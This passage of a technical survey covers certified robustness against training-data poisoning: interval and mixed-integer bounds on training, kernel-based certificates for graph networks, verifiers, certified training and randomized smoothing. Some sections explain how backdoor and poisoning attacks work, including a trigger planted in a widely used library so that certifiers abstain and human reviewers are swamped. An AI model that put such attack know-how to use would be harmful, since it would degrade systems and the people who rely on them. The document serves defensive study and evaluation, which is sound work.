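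The width of the bounds depends on the type of attack as well as the number of samples affected. On a small classification task, flipping five labels gave bounds about as wide as slightly altering the features of 200 samples, because a flipped label in a two-class problem is as wrong as it can be. In regression, altered features widen the bounds more than altered labels do, because a label can be off by a small amount and enters only the backward pass, while an altered feature also affects the forward pass.

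Tasks with more than two classes are harder because the interval bounds on their loss are particularly loose. Some of this looseness may be avoidable, since the softmax formula printed in the 2024 paper's appendix bounds the numerator and denominator separately, as in the example that gave a probability of 1.99. For the ten MNIST digits, Sosnin and colleagues assumed that only the labels were poisoned and compressed each image to 32 numbers before training. Their certified accuracy was higher than a randomized smoothing method's when few labels were flipped, but a method that takes a vote among 3,000 separately trained models did better throughout.

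They also attacked their own models to see how loose the bounds were. In one test on the electricity data, the attacker could shift the features of 2,000 records per batch by up to 0.02, and tried to push chosen weights as far as possible in various directions. The poisoned weights stayed close to the clean ones throughout training, while the certified intervals were much wider. A stronger attack might have closed part of this gap, but for a network of this size, nobody knows how much of it comes from a weak attack and how much from loose bounds.

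## Tightening the bounds by exact optimisation

Interval bounds are loose largely because they let the training input x take a different value each time it appears. A certifier can avoid this by writing the training computation as equations and inequalities in which x is a single variable. An optimisation solver then finds the largest and smallest values of each weight that satisfy them all.

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the difference in *MIBP-Cert* with a tiny network. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie in [0, 2]. One hidden unit outputs the positive part of x₁ + x₂, another outputs the positive part of x₁ − x₂, and the network subtracts the first from the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the result to [−4, 2], but the exact maximum is 0. The network can't reach 2 because the first unit outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second outputs 2 only when x₁ = 2.

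### Writing a training step as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program asks for the largest or smallest value of an expression, subject to constraints, when some variables must be whole numbers. Here the whole-number variables are all 0 or 1 and act as switches. One set of switches can describe the attacker. Let s_i be 1 if the attacker alters sample i, and let x̃_i be the altered version of x_i. The constraints

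x_i − εs_i ≤ x̃_i ≤ x_i + εs_i and s_1 + … + s_N ≤ n

then allow changes of up to ε in at most n samples.

Each ReLU also needs a switch, a. Suppose the unit's input u lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Its output z must satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ Ua, z ≤ u − L(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces z = u, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. L and U are called big-M constants because textbooks often write a single large number M in their place.

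Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, contains exponentials and logarithms that such constraints can't express exactly. For classification, the methods that follow training step by step instead use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), where y is the label (1 or −1) and f is the network's output. This is a ReLU applied to 1 − yf, so the same four constraints describe it. The backward pass reuses the switches from the forward pass, since the derivative of a ReLU is its switch, a.

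The remaining constraints encode the multiplications. For a finished network, these multiply known weights by unknown inputs, so the constraints are linear. During training the weights are unknown too, so the constraints contain products of two variables. These "bilinear" terms make the program much harder to solve.

Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. The solver first relaxes the problem by letting switches take fractional values and each product lie anywhere in a flat-sided envelope around its true values. The relaxed problem is easier to solve, and its maximum can't be below the true one. The solver then splits the problem, for instance into the cases a = 0 and a = 1, and relaxes each part again. It discards any part whose relaxed maximum is no better than a solution it has already found to the original problem. The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of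 switches.

The amount of splitting the solver needs depends on how tight the starting limits are. When u = 0, the correct ReLU output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow an output of up to 1.2 with L = −2 and U = 3, and up to 12 with L = −20 and U = 30. The looseness of the relaxation for products also depends on the starting limits. For a weight in [0.45, 0.55] and an input in [0.9, 1.1], the envelope at the centre allows values from 0.495 to 0.505, where the true product is 0.5. Certifiers usually compute the starting limits with interval arithmetic, the faster method, before running the slower solver.

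### Solving one step at a time

MIBP-Cert bounds the weights separately for each training update. A single program could in principle describe the whole training run, but Lorenz and colleagues considered this infeasible. For each update, the method builds one program containing the forward pass, loss, backward pass and weight change, then solves it twice per weight, once for the maximum and once for the minimum. A model with 102 weights needs 204 optimisations per update. Only these bounds carry over to the next update.

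In the one-weight example, the second update turns θ into

θ − 0.5x(θx − 1) = θ(1 − 0.5x²) + 0.5x

with θ anywhere in [0.45, 0.55] and x anywhere in [0.9, 1.1]. The smallest result is 0.718, at θ = 0.45 and x = 0.9. The largest is 0.777, at θ = 0.55 and x ≈ 0.909. Intervals gave [0.628, 0.877].

No attacker can produce 0.777, because a weight of 0.55 after the first update requires x = 1.1. Solving both updates together ensures that they use the same x. The first update gives θ = 0.5x, so the second gives x − 0.25x³, which rises steadily from 0.718 at x = 0.9 to 0.767 at x = 1.1. Intervals lose the dependencies between quantities within an update. Solving one update at a time keeps those dependencies but loses the one between the current weights and the data that produced them. Solving the whole run at once keeps both.

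Carrying the three calculations further gives:

| Updates | Intervals | Each step solved exactly | Whole run solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.450, 0.550] | [0.450, 0.550] | [0.450, 0.550] |
| 2 | [0.628, 0.877] | [0.718, 0.777] | [0.718, 0.767] |
| 3 | [0.644, 1.117] | [0.834, 0.912] | [0.853, 0.879] |
| 4 | [0.518, 1.348] | [0.879, 0.993] | [0.887, 0.972] |
| 5 | [0.252, 1.642] | [0.897, 1.041] | [0.900, 1.028] |

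Both exact methods settle at [0.909, 1.111], the range of weights that fit the sample perfectly. Unlike the intervals, the exact ranges can shrink, because the exact methods treat the old weight as the same variable on both sides of the subtraction.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that MIBP-Cert avoids the divergence they had found in FullCert. Under their convexity assumption, an update moves every possible set of weights closer to its optimum, and an exact program preserves this for each set. They report no divergence in their experiments.

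The argument doesn't rule out divergence in general, because after each update the method encloses the reachable weights in a box that includes corners no run reached. For example, a linear model with three weights might be trained on clean data with the squared-error loss from the one-weight example. Suppose each feature has a mean square of 0.5 and each pair of features has a mean product of 0.4. With a step size of 1, if two runs' weights differ by d₁, d₂ and d₃, their first weights differ by 0.5d₁ − 0.4d₂ − 0.4d₃ after the next update. The distance between any two runs shrinks by at least 10% per update. But if each weight starts with an interval of width w, the exact new interval has width 0.5w + 0.4w + 0.4w = 1.3w. The box therefore grows by 30% per update even though the solver is exact at every step. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Strongly correlated features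 like these are common in real data.

### Certified accuracy and running time

Lorenz and colleagues compared MIBP-Cert with FullCert and with the interval and linear bounds of Abstract Gradient Training. On Two-Moons, with an attacker who can shift every feature of every training sample, the certified accuracies were:

| Budget for each feature | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
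|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

At the two smaller budgets, the extra precision did not improve the results. At 0.01, MIBP-Cert lost about two points from its best figure, while the other methods lost more than twelve. The comparison with FullCert is only approximate because its figures come from the original paper, which used 1,000 training points and cross-entropy, whereas MIBP-Cert used 100 points and the hinge loss. For Abstract Gradient Training, Lorenz and colleagues trained new models to match their own.

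The MIBP-Cert paper also describes its method's training as much more stable than FullCert's, citing standard deviations across random seeds of 0.05 to 0.06 against 3.6 to 11.2. The two sets of figures are probably in different units. The test set has 200 examples, so each one changes the score by half a percentage point, and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points would mean that nearly every run scored exactly the same. If 0.06 is instead a fraction, it means six percentage points, and MIBP-Cert's spread would be about half of FullCert's at the largest budget and slightly wider at the smallest.

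The gains were larger on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and 100 test patients. MIBP-Cert's certified accuracy was 94% against FullCert's 83% at a budget of 0.001, and 51% against 38% at 0.01. On two classes of the Iris flower dataset, MIBP-Cert certified every test flower at a budget of 0.1, where FullCert certified 88%. With all three Iris classes it led by four points, which is one flower in the test set of 25.

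The networks were very small, with 102 weights by default and at most 152 in the timing tests. In the default setting, the training set fits into one batch, so five to ten passes means five to ten updates. One pass took 19 seconds at the smallest budget, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. Each task used up to 32 processor cores. Lorenz and colleagues say that training time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but it grew faster than that in their own measurements. The first pass took 0.75 seconds with 27 weights and 27.7 seconds with 152, which is 37 times as long for less than six times as many weights.

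Larger batches and budgets also give the solver more work, because more units could be either on or off. Over the first two updates, it explored 4 branches with batches of 10 samples and a budget of 0.01, and 174,552 with batches of 100 and a budget of 0.1.

### Missing answers and flattering answers

The constraints in MIBP-Cert can, for example, allow feature values to increase but not decrease, or prevent any changes to samples of one class. Lorenz and colleagues used this flexibility on the health survey with missing answers, which covers 714 people over 50. The model uses 14 categorical features to predict how often each person visits a doctor.

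Each possible answer to a question has a 0-or-1 variable, and exactly one variable per question must equal 1. If the answer is missing, any of that question's variables can be the one that equals 1. To model people who overstate their mental health, the program allows each reported level to be either correct or one level too high, except the lowest, which is taken as correct.

| Assumed fault in the training data | Predictions certified unchanged | Certified accuracy |
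|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.3% |
| Missing answers on mental health | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| Missing answers on any question | 95.8% | 53.5% |
| Overstated mental health | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The test set is a tenth of the survey, about 71 people, so the last row means that six predictions had no certificate. The model is a weak predictor even if all the answers are assumed to be honest. Still, an analyst can tell which 65 predictions don't depend on the honesty of the answers, which a distance-based certificate could not show.

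These certificates still solve training one step at a time, so the program may give a missing answer a different value at every update, even though the answer has only one true value. A limit on the total number of altered samples has a similar problem when training uses several batches, because each program covers only one batch. Lorenz and colleagues claim to support such a limit only when the whole dataset is a single batch.

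### Solving more of the run together

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues measured what it costs to discard the history between updates. They trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 half-moon points, in 14 updates, and let the attacker flip one label. They then solved for the weights in blocks of 1, 3, 5, 7 or all 14 updates and added up the widths of the ten weight intervals. Plain interval arithmetic gave a total of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds. The optimisation methods gave:

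| Updates solved together | Linear relaxation: total width (time) | Exact program: total width (time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 (66 s) | 199 (290 s) |
| 3 | 275 (60 s) | 79 (15 hours) |
| 5 | 244 (86 s) | 52 (15 hours) |
| 7 | 229 (105 s) | 65 (19 hours) |
| 14 | 208 (157 s) | 15 (54 minutes) |

Solving each update exactly, as MIBP-Cert does, gives bounds about 40% narrower than the interval method's. Solving the whole training run exactly gives bounds less than a thirteenth as wide as MIBP-Cert's. Most of the interval method's looseness on this task therefore comes from discarding information about earlier updates.

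The linear relaxation replaces every product with its envelope and lets every switch take a fractional value. The attacker can then flip many labels partway, as long as the parts add up to one flip. The relaxation is fast, but even over all 14 updates its bounds are slightly looser than those from solving each update exactly.

Blocks of intermediate length took longer and gave looser bounds than the full run, probably because each optimisation was limited to one hour. With blocks of seven, the second block needs 20 optimisations, and the 19 hours taken is close to the 20 hours they would need if every one reached its limit. That block starts from a box containing infinitely many possible weights, whereas the full run starts from known weights, so choosing which label to flip determines everything else.

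With at most one flip there are only 129 possible datasets, including the clean one, and Sosnin and colleagues also trained a model on each. For every weight, at least one flip reached the certified limit, so the exact program had found the true range. A small number of inputs still had no certificate even though no flip could change their prediction, because a box with correct sides also contains combinations of weight values that no single dataset produces. Sosnin and colleagues suggest also bounding combinations of weights, which would replace the box with a tighter shape that has slanted faces.

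### The attack, the training and the test in one program

In their 2026 paper, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues put the attacker's changes, every training step and the final predictions on a test set into one optimisation program. The program directly maximises the attacker's goal, such as the number of test errors, without computing a box of separate limits on the final weights.

Any feasible solution of this program is a working attack, because it specifies a permitted dataset, the weights that training on that dataset produces, and the errors those weights make. Anyone can check it by retraining. The solver also keeps a dual bound, which is the highest value that any unexplored part of the problem could still reach. No permitted attack can do more damage than this bound, so it is a certificate. Suppose the test set has 40 points, the best attack found causes 12 errors, and the dual bound is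 15. Accuracy under the worst attack is then between 25 and 28 out of 40. The answer is exact when the best attack's error count equals the dual bound. If time runs out first, the dual bound still holds.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues added three techniques to close the gap sooner:

- They tighten the big-M constants on the test predictions by solving smaller optimisation problems first. Doing this for every test point would need two hard problems per point, so they bound one artificial point that stands for the whole test set, which needs only two.
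- When the attacker can replace samples with arbitrary ones, they model the n replacements separately and let switches substitute their gradients for those of the removed samples. The clean samples then keep their tight limits.
- They search for attacks directly by swapping a few poisoned and clean labels at a time and retraining many models in parallel on a graphics processor.

They tried these on Iris with eight arbitrary replacements. The first two techniques lowered the dual bound faster but hardly helped find better attacks, whereas the direct search found strong attacks quickly.

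All the experiments use linear models, with at most one hour and eight processor threads per problem:

| Dataset | Training / test samples | Task | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 / 20 | two classes | replace 8 samples |
| Diabetes | 320 / 89 | predict disease progression | shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons | 100 / 40 | two classes, 9 polynomial features | flip labels |

For Diabetes, the attacker aimed to keep the loss high throughout training. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate, so training never settled. On Halfmoons, the solver proved optimality only for five or fewer flipped labels. At five flips, the proof covers all 79,375,496 permitted datasets. The retraining search can sometimes prove optimality by trying every possibility, but only at four or fewer flips, so the solver handled one more flip than brute force in this test.

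Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues report that the existing incomplete methods certified 0% of test predictions in all these settings. They attribute this to the small datasets, where each poisoned sample has more influence. The result is consistent with MIBP-Cert's 81% on a similar half-moons dataset, which concerns tiny shifts in features, because flipped labels and replaced samples do far more damage. However, they give the 0% in a single sentence that cites four papers, including MIBP-Cert, without a separate figure for each.

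They also say that their dual bound is never weaker than an existing incomplete certificate, even when the solver runs out of time. This is true for the interval methods, because the program's starting limits come from intervals. It isn't guaranteed for MIBP-Cert, because a solver that stops early may give a bound little better than a relaxation of the whole run, and in the table above such a relaxation was looser than solving each step exactly, as MIBP-Cert does.

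### How the two groups describe each other's work

In Lorenz and colleagues' comparison table, MIBP-Cert is the only method that handles complex threat models and keeps its bounds stable. According to the table, Sosnin and colleagues' method also can't handle categorical features. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues describe Lorenz and colleagues' methods as "more limited in scope" and as a subset of their own more general approach. Their reasons are that Lorenz and colleagues consider only small changes to all samples and optimise a single update at a time.

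The table's comparison of MIBP-Cert with the 2024 interval-based algorithm is largely fair, but it omits the mixed-integer versions that Sosnin and colleagues published later, which avoid much of the looseness criticised there. Sosnin and colleagues are right that MIBP-Cert handles one update at a time. Their other criticism applies to MIBP-Cert's main experiments but not to its definition, which allows a cap on the number of altered samples and constraints that link samples. They also provide encodings for removing and replacing samples.

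Lorenz and colleagues have certified small ReLU networks and survey data with their programs. Sosnin and colleagues have solved whole runs exactly, but only for linear models. Neither published approach therefore covers everything the other does, but the programs are nearly the same, so a single implementation could probably offer both.

### Replacing a very wide network by a kernel

A third research group, in Munich, doesn't follow the training steps at all. Its starting point is the neural tangent kernel, which assigns a number to each pair of samples:

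Q_ij = the average of ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j) over random starting weights

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to its weights. If Q_ij is large, a training step on sample i strongly affects the output for sample j. In an ordinary network this relationship changes as the weights change. In the limit of infinite width it stays fixed, and for many architectures a formula gives its value.

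Training such a network on the hinge loss, with a penalty on large weights in the last layer, leads to the same classifier as a support vector machine with kernel Q. This is an older type of model with one number α_i for each labelled sample, between 0 and a constant C. Its prediction for a test input t is the sign of

y_1α_1Q_t1 + … + y_mα_mQ_tm

Finding the α values is a convex problem, so a short list of optimality conditions identifies the solution. α_i is 0 if the model fits sample i by more than the margin, C if it fits by less, and can be any value from 0 to C if the sample is exactly on the margin. Gosch and colleagues replace the training run in the attacker's program with these conditions, using two switches for each sample. The number of training steps then no longer matters, and the size of the program depends on the number of labelled samples. With 20 labelled samples, the program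 has 541 variables, including 40 switches.

Gosch and colleagues' attacker changes features, which alters the kernel. Their method, QPCert, bounds each entry of the kernel separately and relaxes the products of α and Q, so it is incomplete. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, consider flipped labels, which leave the kernel unchanged. The program then has to multiply an unknown label y_i, equal to 1 or −1, by an unknown α_i. Linear constraints can express this product, z_i, exactly:

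−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − y_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + y_i) − α_i

The constraints force z_i = α_i when y_i = 1 and z_i = −α_i when y_i = −1. The same technique handles the other products in the program, so LabelCert needs no relaxation and is exact for the kernel model.

### Results on graphs

Both methods suit tasks with few labels, so the group tested them on graphs. In a typical case, a citation network, each node is a paper and only a few papers have a topic label. A graph neural network predicts the topics of the rest by combining each paper's features with those of its neighbours.

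Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation network, with 20 labelled nodes and 1,215 unlabelled ones. QPCert certified a useful share of predictions even when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node. All the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that ignores the links. On synthetic graphs, more links raised certified accuracy against small changes and lowered it against large ones.

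Gosch and colleagues also attacked the models and found that the certificates were nearly tight for small budgets but had a visible gap for larger ones. The gap makes it risky to compare architectures, as they acknowledge, since one may score higher only because its bounds are tighter. The simplest architecture they tested, whose kernel bounds are the tightest, did particularly well.

LabelCert is exact, so its comparisons don't have this problem. On the Karate Club, a small social network, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that one flipped label could cut the accuracy of a standard graph network by 50%. A version without the ReLU was much more robust to the worst flip, but no architecture was the most robust on every dataset.

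Sabanayagam and colleagues also certify the whole test set at once, against an attacker who must choose one set of labels for all the predictions. Doing so showed that, for most architectures, extra label flips did hardly any further damage over a middle range of budgets. Attacks in earlier work had not shown this plateau.

The main limit is the number of labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that LabelCert is practical for 20 to 40 labels in two-class tasks. The paper's own method, which splits the labels into groups, comes close to LabelCert on Cora-ML with 5% of labels flipped and beats it with 10%. A looser method can beat an exact one only because the two certify different models. LabelCert finds the exact robustness of a single network, and another model may be more robust.

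*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at a few hundred labels and presents a faster method, ScaLabelCert. Under certain conditions, ScaLabelCert computes an exact certificate against label flips in polynomial time, and it scales to the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

One case it covers is a wide network trained with a regression loss, which is equivalent to kernel regression. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. With two classes, flipping a label shifts the prediction by a fixed amount, regardless of which other labels are flipped. The worst set of r flips therefore consists of the r flips that are most harmful individually, which can be found by sorting the samples by the harm each flip does.

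### From infinite width to a real network

No real network is infinitely wide. If the narrowest layer has w units, the theory bounds the gap between the network's output and the support vector machine's by a constant times (ln w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows. The bound shrinks slowly, since increasing w from a thousand to a million reduces (ln w)/√w only by a factor of about 16, from 0.22 to 0.014.

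A certificate transfers to a real network only if the kernel model's worst-case score is further from zero than this gap. The published bound doesn't specify its constant, so a defender can't use it to calculate how wide a given network must be. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the certificate becomes incomplete when the network isn't wide enough, as do Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues. This seems too mild, because if the defender ignores the gap and applies the kernel result directly, the real network could change a prediction that the certificate covers, and the method would then be unsound for that network.

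Gosch and colleagues call the finite-width guarantee probabilistic, but in a different sense from randomized smoothing, where the chance of error comes from the certifier's random samples. The kernel calculation involves no sampling, and its chance of error comes from the network's random starting weights, which may leave the network unusually far from its infinite-width limit. Only a wider network can reduce this risk, which can't be quantified without the constants.

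Gosch and colleagues report results only for the infinite-width limit, so the models they certified were support vector machines. Sabanayagam and colleagues claim the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks, but that claim also depends on the infinite-width limit.

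## Certifying the prediction when the weights are uncertain

Once training has given every weight an interval, the certifier runs the network on the test input. If the attacker can change that input, each of its features becomes an interval too, and every layer multiplies interval inputs by interval weights under the same rules as in training. This gives each class a lowest and a highest possible score. The certificate holds if the correct class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest score.

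With two classes, the model needs only a single score and a threshold. Suppose the one-weight model predicts class 1 whenever θx exceeds 0.6, and the attacker can move the test input from 1 to any value in [0.9, 1.1]. After two updates, interval arithmetic puts θ in [0.628, 0.877]. The lowest score is then 0.628 × 0.9 = 0.565, which is below 0.6, so interval arithmetic can't certify the prediction. Solving the updates exactly raises the lower limit on θ to 0.718 and the lowest score to 0.646, which certifies class 1 and shows that the intervals were too loose. Further training wouldn't help the interval method, because its lower limit on θ peaks at 0.644 after the third update, where the lowest score is still only 0.580.

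With several classes, a failed check can still rule some classes out. Suppose a driving system classifies a lane marking, with possible scores of 2.1 to 3.0 for "lane marking", 1.2 to 2.4 for "person" and 0.4 to 1.9 for "clear road". "Clear road" cannot score highest, but "person" might. Sosnin and colleagues let the defender specify a set of safe answers for each input, and point out that mistaking a lane marking for a person is safe, while the reverse is not. The certificate then requires only that the safe set include every class that could still score highest.

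Comparing the limits of separate scores also loses information about how the scores vary together. If one class scores θx + 0.2 and another scores θx, the first is always 0.2 higher. With θ in [0.628, 0.877], however, their ranges are [0.765, 1.165] and [0.565, 0.965], which overlap, so the check fails. Verifiers for ordinary networks avoid this by bounding the difference between the two scores.

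### Why uncertain weights give looser bounds

The clean model has θ = 0.75, so moving the test input over [0.9, 1.1] gives scores from 0.675 to 0.825, a width of 0.15. With the interval weights, the width is 0.40. Poisoning causes some of this increase by changing the weight, but the weights an attacker can actually produce give a width of only 0.20. About four fifths of the increase comes from weights that no attacker can produce.

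The bounds become looser in larger networks. When the weights are known, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every unit in the first layer, and the looseness starts only when later layers combine units that depend on the same inputs. When the weights are intervals, the box of weights already contains combinations that training cannot reach, and the bounds at each layer allow for the worst of them. Weights also far outnumber inputs. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, while a network that classifies it with one hidden layer of 100 units has 79,510 weights.

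Branch and bound is also less effective when the weights are uncertain. With known weights, the output becomes a linear function of the input once the solver has fixed every ReLU as on or off, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute. But when the weights can vary too, the output still contains products of weights from every layer, so minimizing it remains hard even after every ReLU is fixed.

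### What a joint certificate adds against backdoors

Two separate certificates can't rule out a backdoor attack, which combines poisoned training data with a trigger in the test input. If the threshold in the example is raised to 0.66, the clean model still passes an inference-only check because it scores at least 0.675 on every permitted test input. Every poisoned model also passes the training-only check because its weight, and therefore its score on the unchanged test input, is at least 0.718. But an attacker who lowers both the training feature and the test feature to 0.9 reduces the score to 0.646, which changes the prediction.

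A joint certificate covers this pair of changes because it bounds the scores for all weights in the box and all permitted triggers at once. It doesn't cover triggers outside the permitted set. For example, a small ℓ∞ budget allows a faint pattern spread across an image but not a sticker on a road sign.

An ordinary inference certificate proves that small changes to a given input would not alter the deployed model's answer, and this proof holds even if the model is poisoned. If the input already contains the trigger, the certified answer may be the one the attacker wanted. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) found wrong answers being certified in one of their MNIST experiments. On images with the trigger, the certifier proved 94% of predictions stable at a budget of 0.05, although accuracy on such images averaged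 9% across the budgets tested, about the same as guessing.

### Poisoning that makes the proof fail

The attacks mainly aimed to stop the certifier from issuing certificates. Such attacks can leave most predictions without a certificate, but they can't make a sound certifier issue a false one. The harm depends on how the defender uses the certifier.

In offline use, the defender certifies predictions on a test set before deployment to estimate how robust the model will be. A backdoor makes this estimate irrelevant, because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. In one experiment, Lorenz and colleagues added poisoned samples equal to 1% of the training data. At a budget of 0.02, the share of clean test images with certificates fell from 92.1% to 91.5%, which nobody would notice. On images with the trigger, it fell from 92.3% to 15.7%. The largest drop in their experiments was 95 percentage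 points.

In online use, the system certifies each prediction as it makes it. If the proof fails, the system abstains and hands the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a simpler model. The average cost per case is then

cost of the model + (share of abstentions) × (cost of the fallback)

A person takes an estimated thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If a person handles every abstention, raising the abstention rate from 5% to 95% raises the average time per input from 51 to 951 times what the network takes alone. For example, an app store might scan submissions for malware and send uncertified cases to its staff. An attacker who puts the backdoor's trigger into a widely used software library could overwhelm the reviewers and delay legitimate updates. Existing backdoor defences, adapted to this problem, had little or no effect.

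End-to-end certifiers such as FullCert have the same weakness, since they also abstain when the proof fails. Poisoned data that widens the weight intervals would cause more abstentions but no false certificates.

### Verifying a network whose weights are known

Certification is much further advanced when the defender trusts the training data. FullCert, by Lorenz and colleagues, certified 60% of test images in a task of telling two digits apart, allowing changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel to both training and test images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 94% on all ten digits when only the test image can change, with a per-pixel limit of 0.3, 3,000 times as large.

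The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, extends the linear bounds described earlier. CROWN uses a line as a lower bound for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the right class leads by relu(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, where x lies in [−1, 1]. The true minimum is 0.1, so the prediction is safe. A line with slope 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.4, while a slope of 0.5 gives 0.1. The α part of the method uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes for all the units together.

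If the bound is still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, splitting the problem by whether a chosen ReLU is on or off. Each case fixes the sign of the unit's input. The β part adds this constraint to the bound through an adjustable multiplier, so the verifier doesn't need a separate optimisation solver for every case. The calculations run in parallel on a graphics processor. The verifier stops when every case has a positive lower bound, when it finds a real attack, or when it runs out of time.

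Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier contests allowed a small numerical tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample slightly outside the permitted input range, and both could count as correct.

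One of the benchmarks uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the permitted changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Another uses vision transformers for small colour images, but with only two or three layers and a perturbation budget of 1/255, because transformers are harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer benchmark and at least five others, which may favour its tool slightly, although the participants vote on which benchmarks count in the main track.

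### Networks trained to be verifiable

Even a good verifier can certify little when the network is hard to verify. The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the network kept 73% accuracy under a strong collection of attacks, but the verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, could certify only 1.2% of a 500-image sample. Most of the other images are probably safe too, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it.

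Certified training, in the usual sense of the term, adds the bounds to the training loss. Plain intervals work better for this than tighter linear bounds, because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. Training on intervals alone costs a lot of accuracy, however, so current methods minimise a mixture:

(1 − w) × loss on an attacked image + w × interval bound on the worst possible loss

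Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. Lowering w improves ordinary accuracy. It also improves certified accuracy at first, but below some point the network becomes almost impossible to verify.

The two newest methods also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 gives:

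| Method | ℓ∞ 2/255: ordinary / certified accuracy | ℓ∞ 8/255: ordinary / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% |

CC-Dist and AD-CERT differ little. Over six training runs, De Palma found a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points for CC-Dist's average certified accuracy at 2/255 and ±0.50 points at 8/255, so AD-CERT's 0.3-point lead at 8/255 may be due to chance. Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, is within a point of both at 8/255, so about eight years of newer training methods have added little at that budget.

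SortNet does better at 8/255 because its layers guarantee that no score changes by more than the largest change to any pixel (the network is "1-Lipschitz" in the ℓ∞ distance). If the attacker can change each pixel by up to r, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2r, so any prediction with a lead of more than 2r is certified without any search. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited when r is large.

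Lipschitz networks also benefit from more data. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, training on synthetic images has added up to 8% to certified accuracy, and one study on CIFAR-10 found a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set. Networks of this kind can therefore probably exceed SortNet's 40.4%.

The remaining shortfall at 8/255 comes mostly from the network itself rather than from loose proofs. Attacks reduced AD-CERT's accuracy to 36.7%, and the verifier certified 35.8%, so less than 1% of images were undecided. At this perturbation size, the best uncertified network has 74% accuracy under attack, which *Lipschitz Thinking* attributes to training on 300 million generated images. Verifiable networks lose much of that robustness and a good deal of ordinary accuracy.

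### Adding noise to the test input

In randomized smoothing, the defender classifies many copies of the test image, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common answer. This avoids analysing the network's layers. The certificate applies to that answer, not to the network's answer on the original image.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. Let the noise in each pixel be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

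R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. An attacker who shifts the image by r also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r, or r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is a flat surface directly across the attacker's path, and the winning class's probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). It reaches one half exactly when r = R. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

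This argument does not depend on the size or structure of the network, so smoothing works for networks that no deterministic verifier can handle. However, the defender has to estimate p from samples, which takes computation and leaves a small chance of error. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which tests smoothing on small devices, uses 10,000 samples on a Raspberry Pi and 100,000 on a more powerful board.

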